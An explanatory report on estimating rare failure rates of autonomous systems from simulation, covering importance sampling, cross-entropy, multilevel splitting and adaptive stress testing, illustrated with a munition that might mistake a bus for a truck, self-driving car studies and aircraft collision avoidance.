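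The main difficulty is that live data often cannot separate the simulation's parameters (θ) from its discrepancy with reality (δ). Making the simulated engines warmer or adding a missing heat source might explain the same gap at noon but predict different results at dusk. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) likewise models the gap as a function of a system's state and commands, and gives bounds on it that hold with a stated probability. If an error has never been seen in live trials, the estimate of δ depends almost entirely on the starting assumption.

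### Testing parts and multiplying their failure rates

Testers are most tempted to multiply failure rates when a weapon has several safeguards. Suppose the munition attacks a bus only if its recognition software, a map boundary that excludes the bus route, and an operator's abort link all fail. If each fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million engagements. Testers could measure each 1% rate with a few thousand trials, but they would need about three million trials of the whole weapon to support the one-in-a-million figure.

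But suppose the safeguards share an onboard computer, and 5% of the recognition software's failures come from computer faults that disable all three. The joint failure rate is then at least 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000, which is 500 times the rate if the failures were independent. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, and adding a fourth safeguard on the same computer would not reduce its rate.

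To justify a figure of one in a million, testers would have to show that fewer than one in 10,000 software failures also disable the other safeguards. By the zero-failure rule, they would need to observe about 30,000 software failures, none of which disabled the other safeguards. If the software fails in 1% of trials, that takes three million trials, the number that multiplying the probabilities was supposed to avoid.

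Simulation helps with common-cause failures, but engineers have to think of the fault first. For example, they can freeze the simulated computer to see which safeguards survive, and move the abort link to a separate computer if the link fails. Power-grid engineers have a related problem. *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (2026) explains that studying single outages does not reveal how simultaneous ones interact.

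Multiplication is always correct if each rate is conditional on the earlier failures:

P(all fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given the first) × P(third fails, given both)

Testers can estimate these conditional rates by collecting scenes that fool the recognition software and showing them to the operator. An operator who misses 1% of ordinary errors may miss 30% of the errors in these scenes, because a blurred bus can look like a truck to a person too. If the boundary still fails independently 1% of the time, the joint rate is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.3, or about one in 33,000. The estimate is good evidence about the failures in the collection, but the collection may lack a cause of failure that matters in war.

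### Measuring near misses and extrapolating

A shot that lands two meters from the truck and one that lands eight meters away both count as "no bus hit", but the second is more worrying. Recording the distance preserves that difference. Suppose the munition's sideways miss has a standard deviation of three meters, and a miss of more than 12 meters could hit a bus. If misses follow a bell curve, a miss that large happens about once in 16,000 engagements. Testers can estimate this rate from thirty shots, even if none of them misses by that much.

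The shape of the curve matters enormously, however. All three rows below have the same standard deviation:

| Assumed shape | Chance of missing by more than 12 meters |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | One in 16,000 |
| Exponential tails on both sides | One in 290 |
| Student's t with three degrees of freedom, a heavy-tailed curve | One in 160 |

Thirty shots would often be too few to tell these shapes apart. They also leave the standard deviation uncertain by about 13%. If the standard deviation were 3.4 meters, even the bell curve would give a probability of one in 2,400.

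Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, lets testers avoid choosing a shape for the whole curve. For a wide range of distributions, misses beyond a high threshold u approximately follow

P(miss > u + y) = P(miss > u) × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. If ξ is negative, misses have a maximum size. If it is zero, the tail is exponential, and if it is positive, large misses are more common.

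Testers need many large misses to estimate ξ. Suppose 1,000 cheap unarmed flights produce 100 misses beyond five meters, with σ equal to one meter. That many misses still leave ξ uncertain by about 0.2 either way. If ξ is 0, the munition misses by more than 12 meters once in 11,000 engagements. If ξ is 0.2, the rate is one in 800, and if ξ is −0.2, such a miss is impossible.

Testers must also assume that the same mechanism produces both ordinary and extreme misses. Wind and steering errors can plausibly grow from two meters to 12, but a guidance fault that sends the munition toward a different vehicle has a different cause, which measurements from normal flights don't capture. The assumption is even harder to justify for target recognition. Testers could record how confident the network is that a bus is a truck, but that score may not approach the attack threshold smoothly, since a strip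 of tape on the bus might make it jump.

### How much credit each method earns

The table compares what thirty live shots are worth for a common error and a rare one.

| Method | Error in one engagement in five | Error in one engagement in 10,000 or fewer, never seen live |
|---|---|---|
| Paired trials, r about 0.7 | Count as about 40 | Count as 30 |
| Multiplying part rates | Part tests can replace many full shots, if full shots show joint failures about as often as predicted | No credit below the rate of joint failures that testers can rule out |
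| Extrapolating a measurement | Count as about 47 if a bell curve fits | Count as about 3,300 if the bell curve holds out to the failure threshold, and as 30 if nothing supports it |

Under the formula, thirty live shots would count as 59 if r = 0.7, but with only thirty pairs, r could be anywhere from roughly 0.45 to 0.85. The thirty shots could therefore be equivalent to anywhere from 38 to about 105, and a cautious agency should use the low end. The saving at that end is close to what the robot-arm experiments achieved.

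The credit of 3,300 is the largest in the table and the easiest to abuse. It is reasonable only where well-tested physics explains the shape of the distribution's tail and engineers have ruled out a separate fault. Both conditions may hold for a munition's steering, but no comparable physics describes how its seeker misclassifies a bus as a truck.

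## Estimating rare failure rates with importance sampling

If testers draw the conditions of each simulated run at random and count the failures, a rare error will be as scarce in the simulator as the model says it is in the field. This is plain Monte Carlo sampling. With N runs and a failure rate q inside the simulator, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of q, is

√((1 − q)/(Nq))

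Estimating a failure rate q with a relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100/q runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule in powers of ten, with a rate near 10⁻ʳ taking 10ʳ⁺² runs. For a rate of one in a million, testers need about 100 million runs, of which only about 100 will end in failure.

Testing against the commander's limit of one in 10,000 takes only a million runs, which an all-software simulator can probably manage. On the hardware bench, where each approach takes two minutes, a million runs would take nearly four years. *Importance sampling* can give the same precision with far fewer runs. It reduces only the statistical uncertainty in the simulated failure rate, so the validation error still limits what testers can claim about the real munition.

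### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Let f(x) be the probability density that the model gives to a set of conditions x. The testers proceed in four steps:

1. They choose a different density, g(x), that makes failures common, for example by including more dust and more sensor noise.
2. They draw the conditions of each run from g and run the simulator as usual.
3. They give each failure a weight of f(x)/g(x), called the *likelihood ratio*. If the model has dust in 10% of engagements and the testers put it in 50%, a failure in dust gets a weight of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A run without a failure scores zero.
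4. They add up the weights and divide by the total number of runs, including the runs that did not fail.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. Write I(x) = 1 if the munition fails under conditions x, and 0 if it does not. The expected score of one run is then

∫ I(x) × [f(x)/g(x)] × g(x) dx

= ∫ I(x) × f(x) dx = q

The proof requires the sampling density g to be above zero wherever a failure can occur in the model. If testers never sample rainy conditions, the estimate leaves out failures in rain.

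Testers do not have to control every source of variation. On the hardware bench they cannot control the detector's own noise, but because they do not alter it, it has the same probability under f and g, so it cancels out of the weight.

### A worked example

Let x be the random disturbance in the seeker's view of a bus, measured in standard deviations. The simulator draws x from a standard normal distribution, and the munition attacks the bus whenever x exceeds 4.75. This happens about 1.02 times per million engagements, so plain sampling would need about 98 million runs to estimate the rate with a 10% relative error.

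Now the testers draw x from a bell curve centered on 4.75 instead. About half the runs fail, and each failure gets the weight

f(x)/g(x) = e^(−4.75x + 11.28)

where 11.28 is half of 4.75 squared. A failure at 4.75 has a weight of about one in 79,000. A failure at 5.25, which the model makes much less likely, has a weight of about one in 850,000.

The variance of one run's score, divided by q², is

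e^(4.75²) × P(x > 9.5)/q² − 1 ≈ 5.4

For a 10% relative error, the testers need 5.4/0.1², or about 540 runs. Roughly 270 of those runs will fail, with an average weight of two in a million. Dividing the total weight by 540 gives an estimated failure rate of about one in a million. Plain sampling would need about 180,000 times as many runs for the same relative error.

With a threshold of 3.72, the failure rate would be the commander's one in 10,000, and about 420 runs would be enough. The hardware bench could finish them in 14 hours.

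### How a small modeling error changes the answer

All of this assumes the modeled bell curve is correct. The table gives the true failure rate if the real disturbance varies a little more or less than in the simulator, with the threshold still at 4.75.

| Real standard deviation | True failure rate | Compared with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% smaller than modeled | One in 15 million | 0.06 times |
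| As modeled | One in 980,000 | The same |
| 10% larger | One in 127,000 | 7.7 times |
| 20% larger | One in 26,000 | 37 times |

If the real standard deviation is 10% larger than assumed, the munition attacks buses nearly eight times as often as the testers report. They could not detect this from their 540 runs, because they draw x and calculate the weights from assumed curves. Their error bar would still be 10%. The same discrepancy matters little for a common error, since one that occurs in 10% of simulated engagements would occur in about 12% of real ones.

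Near a threshold of 4.75 standard deviations, a 1% error in the standard deviation changes the failure rate by about a quarter. To keep the error in the rate to 10%, testers would have to know the standard deviation to within about 0.4%. That takes about 28,000 measurements of the real disturbance, since the relative error of a standard deviation is about 1/√(2n). Captive passes might supply that many, but testers would still be assuming that the disturbance follows a normal distribution almost five standard deviations out, where 28,000 measurements would probably include no examples. Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated runs needed, but not the number of real-world measurements.

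Engineers can assume a deliberately pessimistic curve for sensor noise instead of measuring it. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, did this for the planning software of a self-driving truck. They assumed bell-curve noise that grows with distance, and treated it as the worst that a sensor meeting its specification would produce. They were looking for individual failures and did not estimate a rate. Testers could treat a failure rate estimated from such a curve as an upper bound only if large errors were no more common in real noise than the curve assumes. Even a wide bell curve can understate errors that arrive in bursts.

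### The cross-entropy method

Testers using a real simulator have to find out where failures begin, which the testers in the example already knew. How many runs they save depends on their choice of g. The ideal g would draw only failures, in proportion to their probability under the model. Every weight would then equal q, so a single run would give the exact answer. Testers cannot build this distribution because they would need to know q first.

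The *cross-entropy method* searches for the closest approximation within a family of simple distributions, such as bell curves. (Cross-entropy is a measure of how far one distribution is from another.) Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, describe it as an adaptive form of importance sampling. Testers need a score for how close each run came to failing, which in the example is x itself:

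1. They make 1,000 runs from the modeled distribution. None fails, but the most dangerous 1% have values of x above about 2.3, with an average of about 2.7.
2. They center the next bell curve on 2.7 and make another 1,000 runs. About 19 exceed 4.75. Weighted by their likelihood ratios, these failures average about 4.9.
3. They center the final bell curve on 4.9 and use it for the estimate.

The search costs 2,000 runs, and the final curve then needs about 540, the same as the curve centered on 4.75.

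Real engagements have many more variables. A two-minute approach with ten updates a second contains 1,200 separate disturbances, and each run's weight is the product of 1,200 ratios. If testers shift each disturbance by just a tenth of a standard deviation, the weights typically spread by a factor of about 30 in either direction, and a handful of runs dominates the average. Chan and Kroese report in *Improved Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* that this makes the usual cross-entropy estimate unreliable in some problems with many variables, and propose a variation whose performance does not decline as variables are added.

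One way to reduce scatter in the weights is to alter the simulation at fewer moments. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) tested self-driving software in simulated traffic that behaved normally except for occasional hostile maneuvers. While the traffic behaves normally, the likelihood ratio is one, so those moments add no scatter to the weight. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) let the sampling distribution depend on the system's current situation, because earlier methods did not scale to long sequences of decisions.

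### Multilevel splitting

Testers can avoid weights with *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. In the example, x exceeds 1.28 in one run in ten. One in ten of those runs also exceeds 2.33, and the same ratio holds from each level to the next, through 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. Multiplying the six one-in-ten probabilities gives one in a million.

For a munition, the levels might be distances from the bus. Testers run a batch of engagements, keep those in which the munition came within the first distance, and save the simulator's state at that moment. They then restart many copies from the saved states with fresh random disturbances, keep those that come within the second distance, and repeat until some hit the bus. The failure rate is the product of the shares that passed each level.

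If every level had a true rate of one in ten and all runs were independent, a 10% relative error would take about 5,400 runs per level, or 32,000 in all. The real number is higher because copies of the same parent resemble each other. Splitting thus takes many more than 540 runs, but testers don't have to choose a sampling distribution. Zare-Noghabi and Shortle (2017) used a simple model of aircraft wakes to study which splitting strategies work best for estimating how often one aircraft flies into another's wake.

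Splitting requires a score that rises gradually as a simulated run approaches failure. If the error is in steering, the score can be how close the weapon is to a bus. If the error is in recognition, the network's confidence that the bus is a truck may jump suddenly, leaving testers no intermediate levels to use.

### Missed failure regions

Importance sampling can also fail in a way that its error bar doesn't show. If the munition in the worked example also attacked the bus when x was below −4.25, this second kind of failure would happen about 10.7 times in a million and raise the total failure rate to 11.7 in a million.

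The testers know only about the first kind and still center their sampling on 4.75. They would draw a value below −4.25 about once in nine quintillion runs. After 540 runs they would report a rate of one in a million with a 10% error, when the true rate is more than eleven times higher, and another billion runs would not change the answer. The estimate is still unbiased because a run below −4.25 would carry a weight of tens of trillions, but no tester will ever see such a run.

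Arief, Huang and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020). As failures become rarer, the true relative error of such an estimate grows exponentially, while the error calculated from the runs very probably looks modest. They argue that both the cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting can have this problem. In the cross-entropy method, a single bell curve can cover one failure region and miss the others. In splitting, the surviving copies may all descend from runs that headed toward the same region. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports that cross-entropy estimates become less stable when failures fall into separate groups, and proposes a more cautious version of the method.

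If testers know all the failure regions, they can use a mixture of bell curves, with one centered on the likeliest failure in each. Otherwise they can draw some runs from the original model. If these plain runs make up 10% of the mixture, no failure can have a weight above ten, so a failure in an unexpected region can no longer badly distort the estimate. But testers would still need about 940,000 runs, on average, to see one failure of the second kind. Ruling out an unknown failure region this way takes nearly as many runs as plain sampling.

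Arief and colleagues instead train a neural network to mark a region that contains every failure, though it may also include some successes. Importance sampling over that region gives an upper bound on the failure rate. Sampling over a region that contains only failures, but may miss some, gives a lower bound. The bounds are guaranteed only if making any condition more extreme never turns a failure into a success. Dust and glare might meet this requirement. The two-sided example does not, because raising x from −4.5 to zero removes the failure.

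*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) proposes an estimator that guarantees a stated accuracy, at a stated confidence, from a limited number of runs. Any such guarantee applies to the failure rate under the modeled disturbances, so it does not account for the 10% error in the standard deviation.

### Accelerated driving tests

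Most public experiments with these methods involve self-driving cars. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) simulated six vehicles on a two-kilometer stretch of highway in California. Five were trained to imitate drivers in recorded traffic, and the sixth ran the driving software being tested. A run counted as dangerous if the time to a collision fell below a threshold. Sampling with the cross-entropy method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling.

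Importance sampling helped most with the rarest events, but even there the gain in precision could be modest. For one driving system, 1.3 million plain runs gave a rate of 12.4 per million, with a standard error of 3.1. With 100,000 runs each, importance sampling gave 19.8 per million with a standard error of 8.9, and plain sampling gave 20 with a standard error of 14.1. But importance sampling also needed a search for the sampling distribution, which took another 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5, half that of importance sampling. For a second system, which steered by camera images, the search took only 20,000 runs.

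In seven of O'Kelly and colleagues' eight published comparisons, the guided estimate was also lower than the plain one, twice by about two and a half standard errors. Chance may explain this, since the comparisons share runs, but a sampler that partly missed a failure region would produce the same pattern. A later method by Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues searches more extensively for separate kinds of failure while estimating their rate.

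In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues cut the number of tests needed by much more. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, they used reinforcement learning to train the surrounding cars to choose when to make a hostile maneuver. They discarded the uneventful moments that make up nearly all driving, so the network learned only from dangerous ones. The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence.

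| Setting | Plain sampling | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

In the test-track experiments, a real car drove on an empty track while software inserted virtual traffic around it. Nobody drove the 25 million plain tests, so that row compares a measurement with a calculation.

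The simulated highway provides a better check, because the researchers also made 234 million plain runs. Crashes were about 20,000 times more common in the trained traffic, at roughly three per thousand runs. After weighting, the rates for each type of crash agreed with those from the plain runs. A different way of training the traffic, in which the network learned from its own current choices, underestimated the crash rate. The researchers could tell only because they had the plain runs for comparison, and testers who need importance sampling usually won't have enough plain runs to check their estimates this way.

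Agreement with plain sampling shows that the mathematics worked, but both methods used the same simulated traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), from the University of Michigan group behind these experiments, reports results for a newer version of the same open-source driving software, Autoware. From about 3,500 simulated laps of the urban track, it estimates 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. The 2023 results for that track imply about one crash in 700,000 tests. The gap is far larger than any error bar from the sampling, but the two projects used different software versions, traffic models and units, so the figures do not show which change mattered.

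Importance sampling is hardly necessary for software that crashes this often, because plain sampling could estimate the crash rate to within 10% in about 33,000 simulated miles. The laps still helped find faults. In one lap, the car got stuck trying to steer around a vehicle entering a roundabout, and Autoware's developers fixed the error after hearing of it.

Simulated human drivers in the Michigan traffic crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), explains that the researchers had adjusted how often simulated drivers make each kind of mistake until the mix of crashes matched real statistics, so part of the agreement is built in. Such a match would not count as validation under the Pentagon's rule against validating a simulation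 with the data used to fit it.

The Michigan researchers also gave Autoware the true positions of other vehicles instead of simulated sensor data, so their crash rate reflects the software's decisions but not its perception errors. A similar test of the munition would skip the seeker, the part most likely to confuse a bus with a truck. Liu and colleagues name sensor realism and human behavior as the two main sources of the gap between simulation and reality.

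Their method for choosing hostile maneuvers increases the frequency of those that would probably cause a crash if a typical human were driving the test car. A failure peculiar to the software, in a situation any person would handle easily, would still occur at roughly its natural rate, so the tests could miss it.

### Radar and aircraft collision avoidance

Military engineers used importance sampling long before anyone tested self-driving cars with it. A radar raises a false alarm when random noise looks like a target, and designers want that to be very rare. *Importance Sampling Applied to Simulation of False Alarm Statistics* (Mitchell, 1981) showed how to simulate such events efficiently. *Importance Sampling for Estimation of Small Probabilities*, a technical report in the Pentagon's research archive, covers false alarms and missed detections in signal processing more generally. The method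 works well for radar when most of the noise comes from heat in the receiver, because the distribution of that noise is known from physics far into the tail, whereas reflections from waves or buildings are harder to model.

Civil aviation offers the closest precedent for using importance sampling on a system that makes decisions. Airliners carry collision avoidance equipment that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) says that engineers judge this equipment by how often simulated aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. If that happened once in a billion encounters, plain sampling would take billions of runs to estimate the rate. Engineers use importance sampling to estimate such low rates, and *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical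 Systems* (2020) lists collision avoidance among the uses of the cross-entropy method.

The simulated encounters come from statistical models of how real aircraft fly near each other. Before developing the newest system, ACAS X, engineers updated these models with nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They later flew 279 scripted encounters with the version for large aircraft and used the results to correct and validate the simulation. Airline pilots then flew with the equipment for nine months in ordinary service, which showed that the alerting and tracking software needed further changes.

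Regulators therefore did not have to rely on simulated rates alone, and the disturbances in the simulator came from a very large record of real flights. According to the review, modelers have to rely on expert judgment for new types of aircraft without such a record. The munition's testers are in the same position because nobody has nine months of recordings of buses and military trucks sharing a road in the war the commander is preparing for.

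## Searching a simulator for its likeliest failures

Importance sampling estimates how often a weapon fails in a simulator, but engineers who want to fix the weapon also need to know how it fails. In *adaptive stress testing*, an algorithm controls everything random in the simulator, such as sensor noise and the movements of other vehicles, and searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) sets out the method and applies it to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for airliners.

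The search has to account for probability because almost any system fails if its surroundings are hostile enough. For example, an oncoming car can swerve across the road too late for any driver to avoid it. Engineers would learn little from a long list of such crashes.

### States, actions and reward

The algorithm works through a simulated engagement one time step at a time. At each step there is a *state*, s, which includes the positions and speeds of the vehicles and whatever the weapon's software remembers. The algorithm chooses an *action*, which is the disturbance x for that step, such as a certain amount of sensor noise. The weapon's software then responds as it normally would, and the algorithm receives a *reward*:

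- During the run, the reward for each step is log p(x | s), the logarithm of the probability density that the model gives to that disturbance. Unlikely disturbances therefore cost more.
- If the run ends in a failure, the algorithm receives a large bonus.
- If it ends without one, the algorithm loses points in proportion to the miss distance, a measure of how far the run was from failing.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the run with the highest total reward is the failure with the most probable combination of disturbances.

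### A bus, a tree and a noisy seeker

Suppose a bus crosses the munition's path in a simulation with three steps. In the first step, the bus driver may brake. In each of the next two, the seeker takes one look at the bus, and the munition attacks if its classifier labels the bus a truck both times. When the bus is in plain view, the classifier makes this error twice only if the noise reaches three standard deviations in each look. If the driver brakes three standard deviations harder than average, the bus stops half hidden behind a tree, and noise of one standard deviation per look is enough.

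All three disturbances follow bell curves, so a disturbance of x standard deviations costs x²/2 points compared with no disturbance.

| Disturbances | Braking | First look | Second look | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No attack |
| Noise alone | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 | Attack |
| Braking, then noise | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 | Attack |

The first runs end without an attack, but their miss distances show that more noise brings the munition closer to one, so the algorithm will probably find the second row first. If it keeps trying other disturbances, it may find the third row, which is about 33 times as likely under the model (e^3.5), but it could miss that row because gentler braking does not hide the bus and so brings no reward.

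Engineers would learn that the seeker confuses half-hidden buses with trucks, a fault they can fix, but not how often it happens. By the end of a successful search, nearly every run produces an attack, but random sampling from the same model would produce one only about once in 28,000 runs.

### Tree search and deep reinforcement learning

Researchers usually run the search in one of two ways. *Monte Carlo tree search* builds a tree of possible engagements, with a branch for each disturbance tried at each step. It follows the branches with the highest scores so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried, then adds a new branch and finishes the run with random disturbances. It uses the result to update the score of every branch along the path.

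Lee and colleagues' version controls the disturbances indirectly, by choosing the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. It can return to any earlier moment by replaying the same seeds from the start. The simulator only has to accept a seed and output how likely the step was, whether a failure occurred and how close the run came to one. A test agency could therefore search for failures in a contractor's seeker software without seeing its code.

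In *deep reinforcement learning*, a neural network takes the current situation as input and outputs a bell curve of disturbances, which training gradually shifts toward likelier failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) compared this method with tree search on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. In one scenario, the network needed about 800,000 simulator steps, while the tree search needed 491 million in total across 100 repeated searches. In an easier scenario, the tree search needed only 1.85 million. The network also found likelier collisions, partly because the tree search used a single seed to set all the disturbances in a step, so it could not leave the sensor noise at zero while moving the pedestrian.

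Researchers have since used adaptive stress testing on ships as well as cars and aircraft. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) is a recent maritime example. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) changes how the tree search picks its final path so that the collisions are more realistic.

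### Near-collisions between simulated airliners

Lee and colleagues used tree search because the Federal Aviation Administration gave them ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state they could not see. In their simulator, the sensors were perfect and pilots always obeyed ACAS X's instructions after a delay of a few seconds. The search algorithm controlled how the pilots flew otherwise.

The researchers searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, running 2,000 simulations of each, and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. They also searched 100 encounters between three aircraft, running 1,000 simulations of each, and found a near mid-air collision in 25. Plain random sampling found none in two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time.

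The 18% is not a failure rate. In almost six million randomly simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had near-collisions at a rate of about 1.7 in 10,000.

Most of the failures required very unusual flying, such as a pilot maneuvering against the instruction before obeying it. In some, an aircraft flying level suddenly climbed or dived toward another as they were about to pass. The simulator left out the traffic alerts that warn real pilots well before the first instruction, so these cases are probably even rarer in practice than in the simulation.

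The three-aircraft search produced a more useful result. ACAS X coordinated aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases each of three aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. The system then told all three to fly at the same vertical rate, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

The researchers also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was designed to replace. They ran two simulators side by side from the same seeds and rewarded the algorithm for near-collisions that happened with one system but not the other. They searched 2,700 encounters in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each.

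| Near-collision with | Paths found | Starting encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X but not TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS but not ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

Paths from the same starting encounter resemble each other, so 10 against 22 is the fairer comparison. If the two systems were equally easy to break, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. ACAS X also did better in random sampling, where it reduced near-collisions by 17% to 54%, depending on the set of encounters.

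The examples were more informative than the totals. ACAS X warns pilots later than TCAS to avoid needless alerts, and in some encounters with fast climbs or descents it warned them too late. Designers could weigh these late warnings against the benefit of fewer alerts.

### What a search leaves unknown

The share of runs that fail in a search depends heavily on how engineers set up the search. Warner and colleagues used the same self-driving truck software in all their tests. In 2,000 plain runs the truck had no collisions, which puts the simulated collision rate below about 0.15% at 95% confidence. After training, adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs on the same maneuver. In earlier trials, changing a single search setting, the learning rate, had moved the share from 96% to 3%.

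A search that finds no failure is also hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the other 82 two-aircraft encounters were safe or the algorithm had missed a failure. Formal verification would settle this for the model by proving mathematically that a failure cannot happen. However, it is hard to apply to large systems, and engineers often have to simplify the model first. Testers could instead plant known faults in the seeker and count how many the search finds, although planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

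Specialists treat finding failures and estimating their probability as separate problems. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) covers methods for each. *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025), a JuliaCon talk based on the book, used one method to find collisions between two simulated aircraft and another to estimate how likely they were.

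### Sampling many failures at once

Adaptive stress testing tends to return variations on one failure. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues tried to sample many different failures, each about as often as it would occur among all failures in the simulator. They used a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, to produce sequences of disturbances. As in the cross-entropy method, they repeatedly refitted the network to the runs that came closest to failure.

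One of their tests used the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, with noise added to six measurements over 200 time steps. The researchers collected 1,000 failures by plain sampling, then checked how many were close to a failure generated by each method. The diffusion method covered 98% of them, and adaptive stress testing covered 0.2%.

Even a perfect sample of failures does not give a failure rate. It might show that 70% of simulated attacks on buses happen in dust, but not whether such attacks happen once in a thousand engagements or once in a million. In the F-16 test, 69% of the generated runs failed, compared with about one in 9,000 ordinary runs.

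*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) showed that a guided search of this kind is a form of importance sampling, so likelihood weights can in principle turn its results into a probability. That probability would apply to the network's learned model of the world, which the method does not require to match the real system.

These samplers can also miss failures. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports that a single model trained on four intersection scenarios missed collisions with cars from some directions, so the researchers trained one model per scenario. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), the sampler covered 80% of the known failures and missed some very rare ones.

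As with importance sampling, researchers need many ordinary simulation runs to check the result. Delecki and colleagues needed two billion runs, or 520 days of computing on one processor core, for a simulated lunar lander that failed about once in 1.8 million runs.

### Choosing live trials from simulated failures

For a weapons program, the best use of these searches is to decide which few live trials are worth paying for. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) proposes taking search software that engineers have tried on cars' automatic emergency brakes and using it to look for jamming or spoofing that defeats a drone's navigation or target identification. Results so far cover only ordinary faults and unusual situations. Because an enemy chooses whether to jam, testers also have no obvious probability to put into the search's reward.

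Before paying for a live trial, testers should discard simulated failures that reveal no fault in the weapon. In two of Koren and colleagues' three scenarios, the pedestrian caused the collision by moving toward the car. The third exposed a fault in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they had stepped off the curb. The researchers recommended counting only collisions for which the car was responsible. The munition's testers would similarly exclude cases in which a bus drives into the blast after it is too late to abort the strike.

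Other failures exist only because of a flaw in the simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a check that repeats each failure several times on other simulators and keeps those that occur on all of them. This saves live trials but can discard real faults. If only one simulator includes dust, the check will discard every failure that dust causes.

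The live trial then has to recreate the conditions of the failure. Testers can park a bus behind a tree, though they cannot make a real seeker produce a particular burst of noise. In the example above, the simulator predicts that the munition will attack the half-hidden bus about once in 40 passes. One clean pass would prove nothing, but 118 clean captive passes would be strong evidence that the simulator had overestimated the failure rate. Without the search, testers sending buses down the road at random would need about 84,000 passes to check the simulator's overall rate of one in 28,000.

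Fremont, Kim and colleagues tried this kind of selection with a real self-driving car in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They simulated 1,294 versions of a right turn in which a pedestrian hesitates in the road, and the car came dangerously close to the pedestrian in about 2% of them. They then ran seven versions on a test track with a dummy as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Versions | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
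|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe versions | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Five of the eight runs were unsafe, including a collision in which the car's software had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The simulation had therefore pointed to real faults. Each unsafe version produced both safe and unsafe runs, so testers who ran each only once might have dismissed a real fault as an artifact of the simulation. The unsafe run in the second row came within 1.9 meters of the dummy, while the simulator had predicted 5.9 meters.

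Setting up took about eight people half a day, and the runs took another half day. The researchers left out one group of simulated failures because their equipment could not easily stage them.

### Why these trials do not give a failure rate

Six of Fremont and colleagues' 23 track runs (26%) were unsafe. This does not estimate how often the car would be unsafe in such turns, because the researchers picked versions likely to go wrong.

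Unsafe versions made up 2% of the simulated turns and safe ones 98%, so weighting the two groups by those shares gives a corrected rate of 0.02 × 5/8 + 0.98 × 1/15, or about 8%. Most of that comes from the one unsafe run in the safe group, and the researchers had chosen that version because it was close to failing. The correction works only if testers pick versions at random within each group and run enough of them.

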